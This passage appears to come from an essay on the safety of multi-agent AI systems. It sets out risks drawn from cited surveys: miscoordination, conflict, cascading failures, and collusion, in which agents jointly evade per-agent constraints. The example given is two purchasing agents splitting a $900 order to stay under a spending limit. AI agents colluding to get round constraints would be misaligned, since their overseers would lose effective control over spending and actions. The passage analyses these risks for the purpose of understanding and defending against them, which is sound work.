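Surveys of multi-agent risk list dangers that a collision proof does not cover. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and coauthors distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The cooperative certificate addresses miscoordination, and worst-case filters partly address conflict. Collusion has no counterpart among robots that run their assigned filters. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes it as agents working together to evade constraints that apply to each individually. Two purchasing agents could do this by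 splitting the $900 order.

The same review lists cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads through a connected system. One of the 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects people to lose track of millions of agents whose interactions nobody intended. This is an opinion, but nobody has a complete list of the agents that may use a public booking system, whereas the Robotarium tracks every robot in its arena.

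Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can predict in general whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With limited memory and running time, the question becomes computable but remains intractable. This rules out a universal test for harmful behavior, but a payment service can still enforce a spending limit, because it can check whether an order fits the balance without predicting what the agent will do. That check does not reveal whether the order is a bribe.
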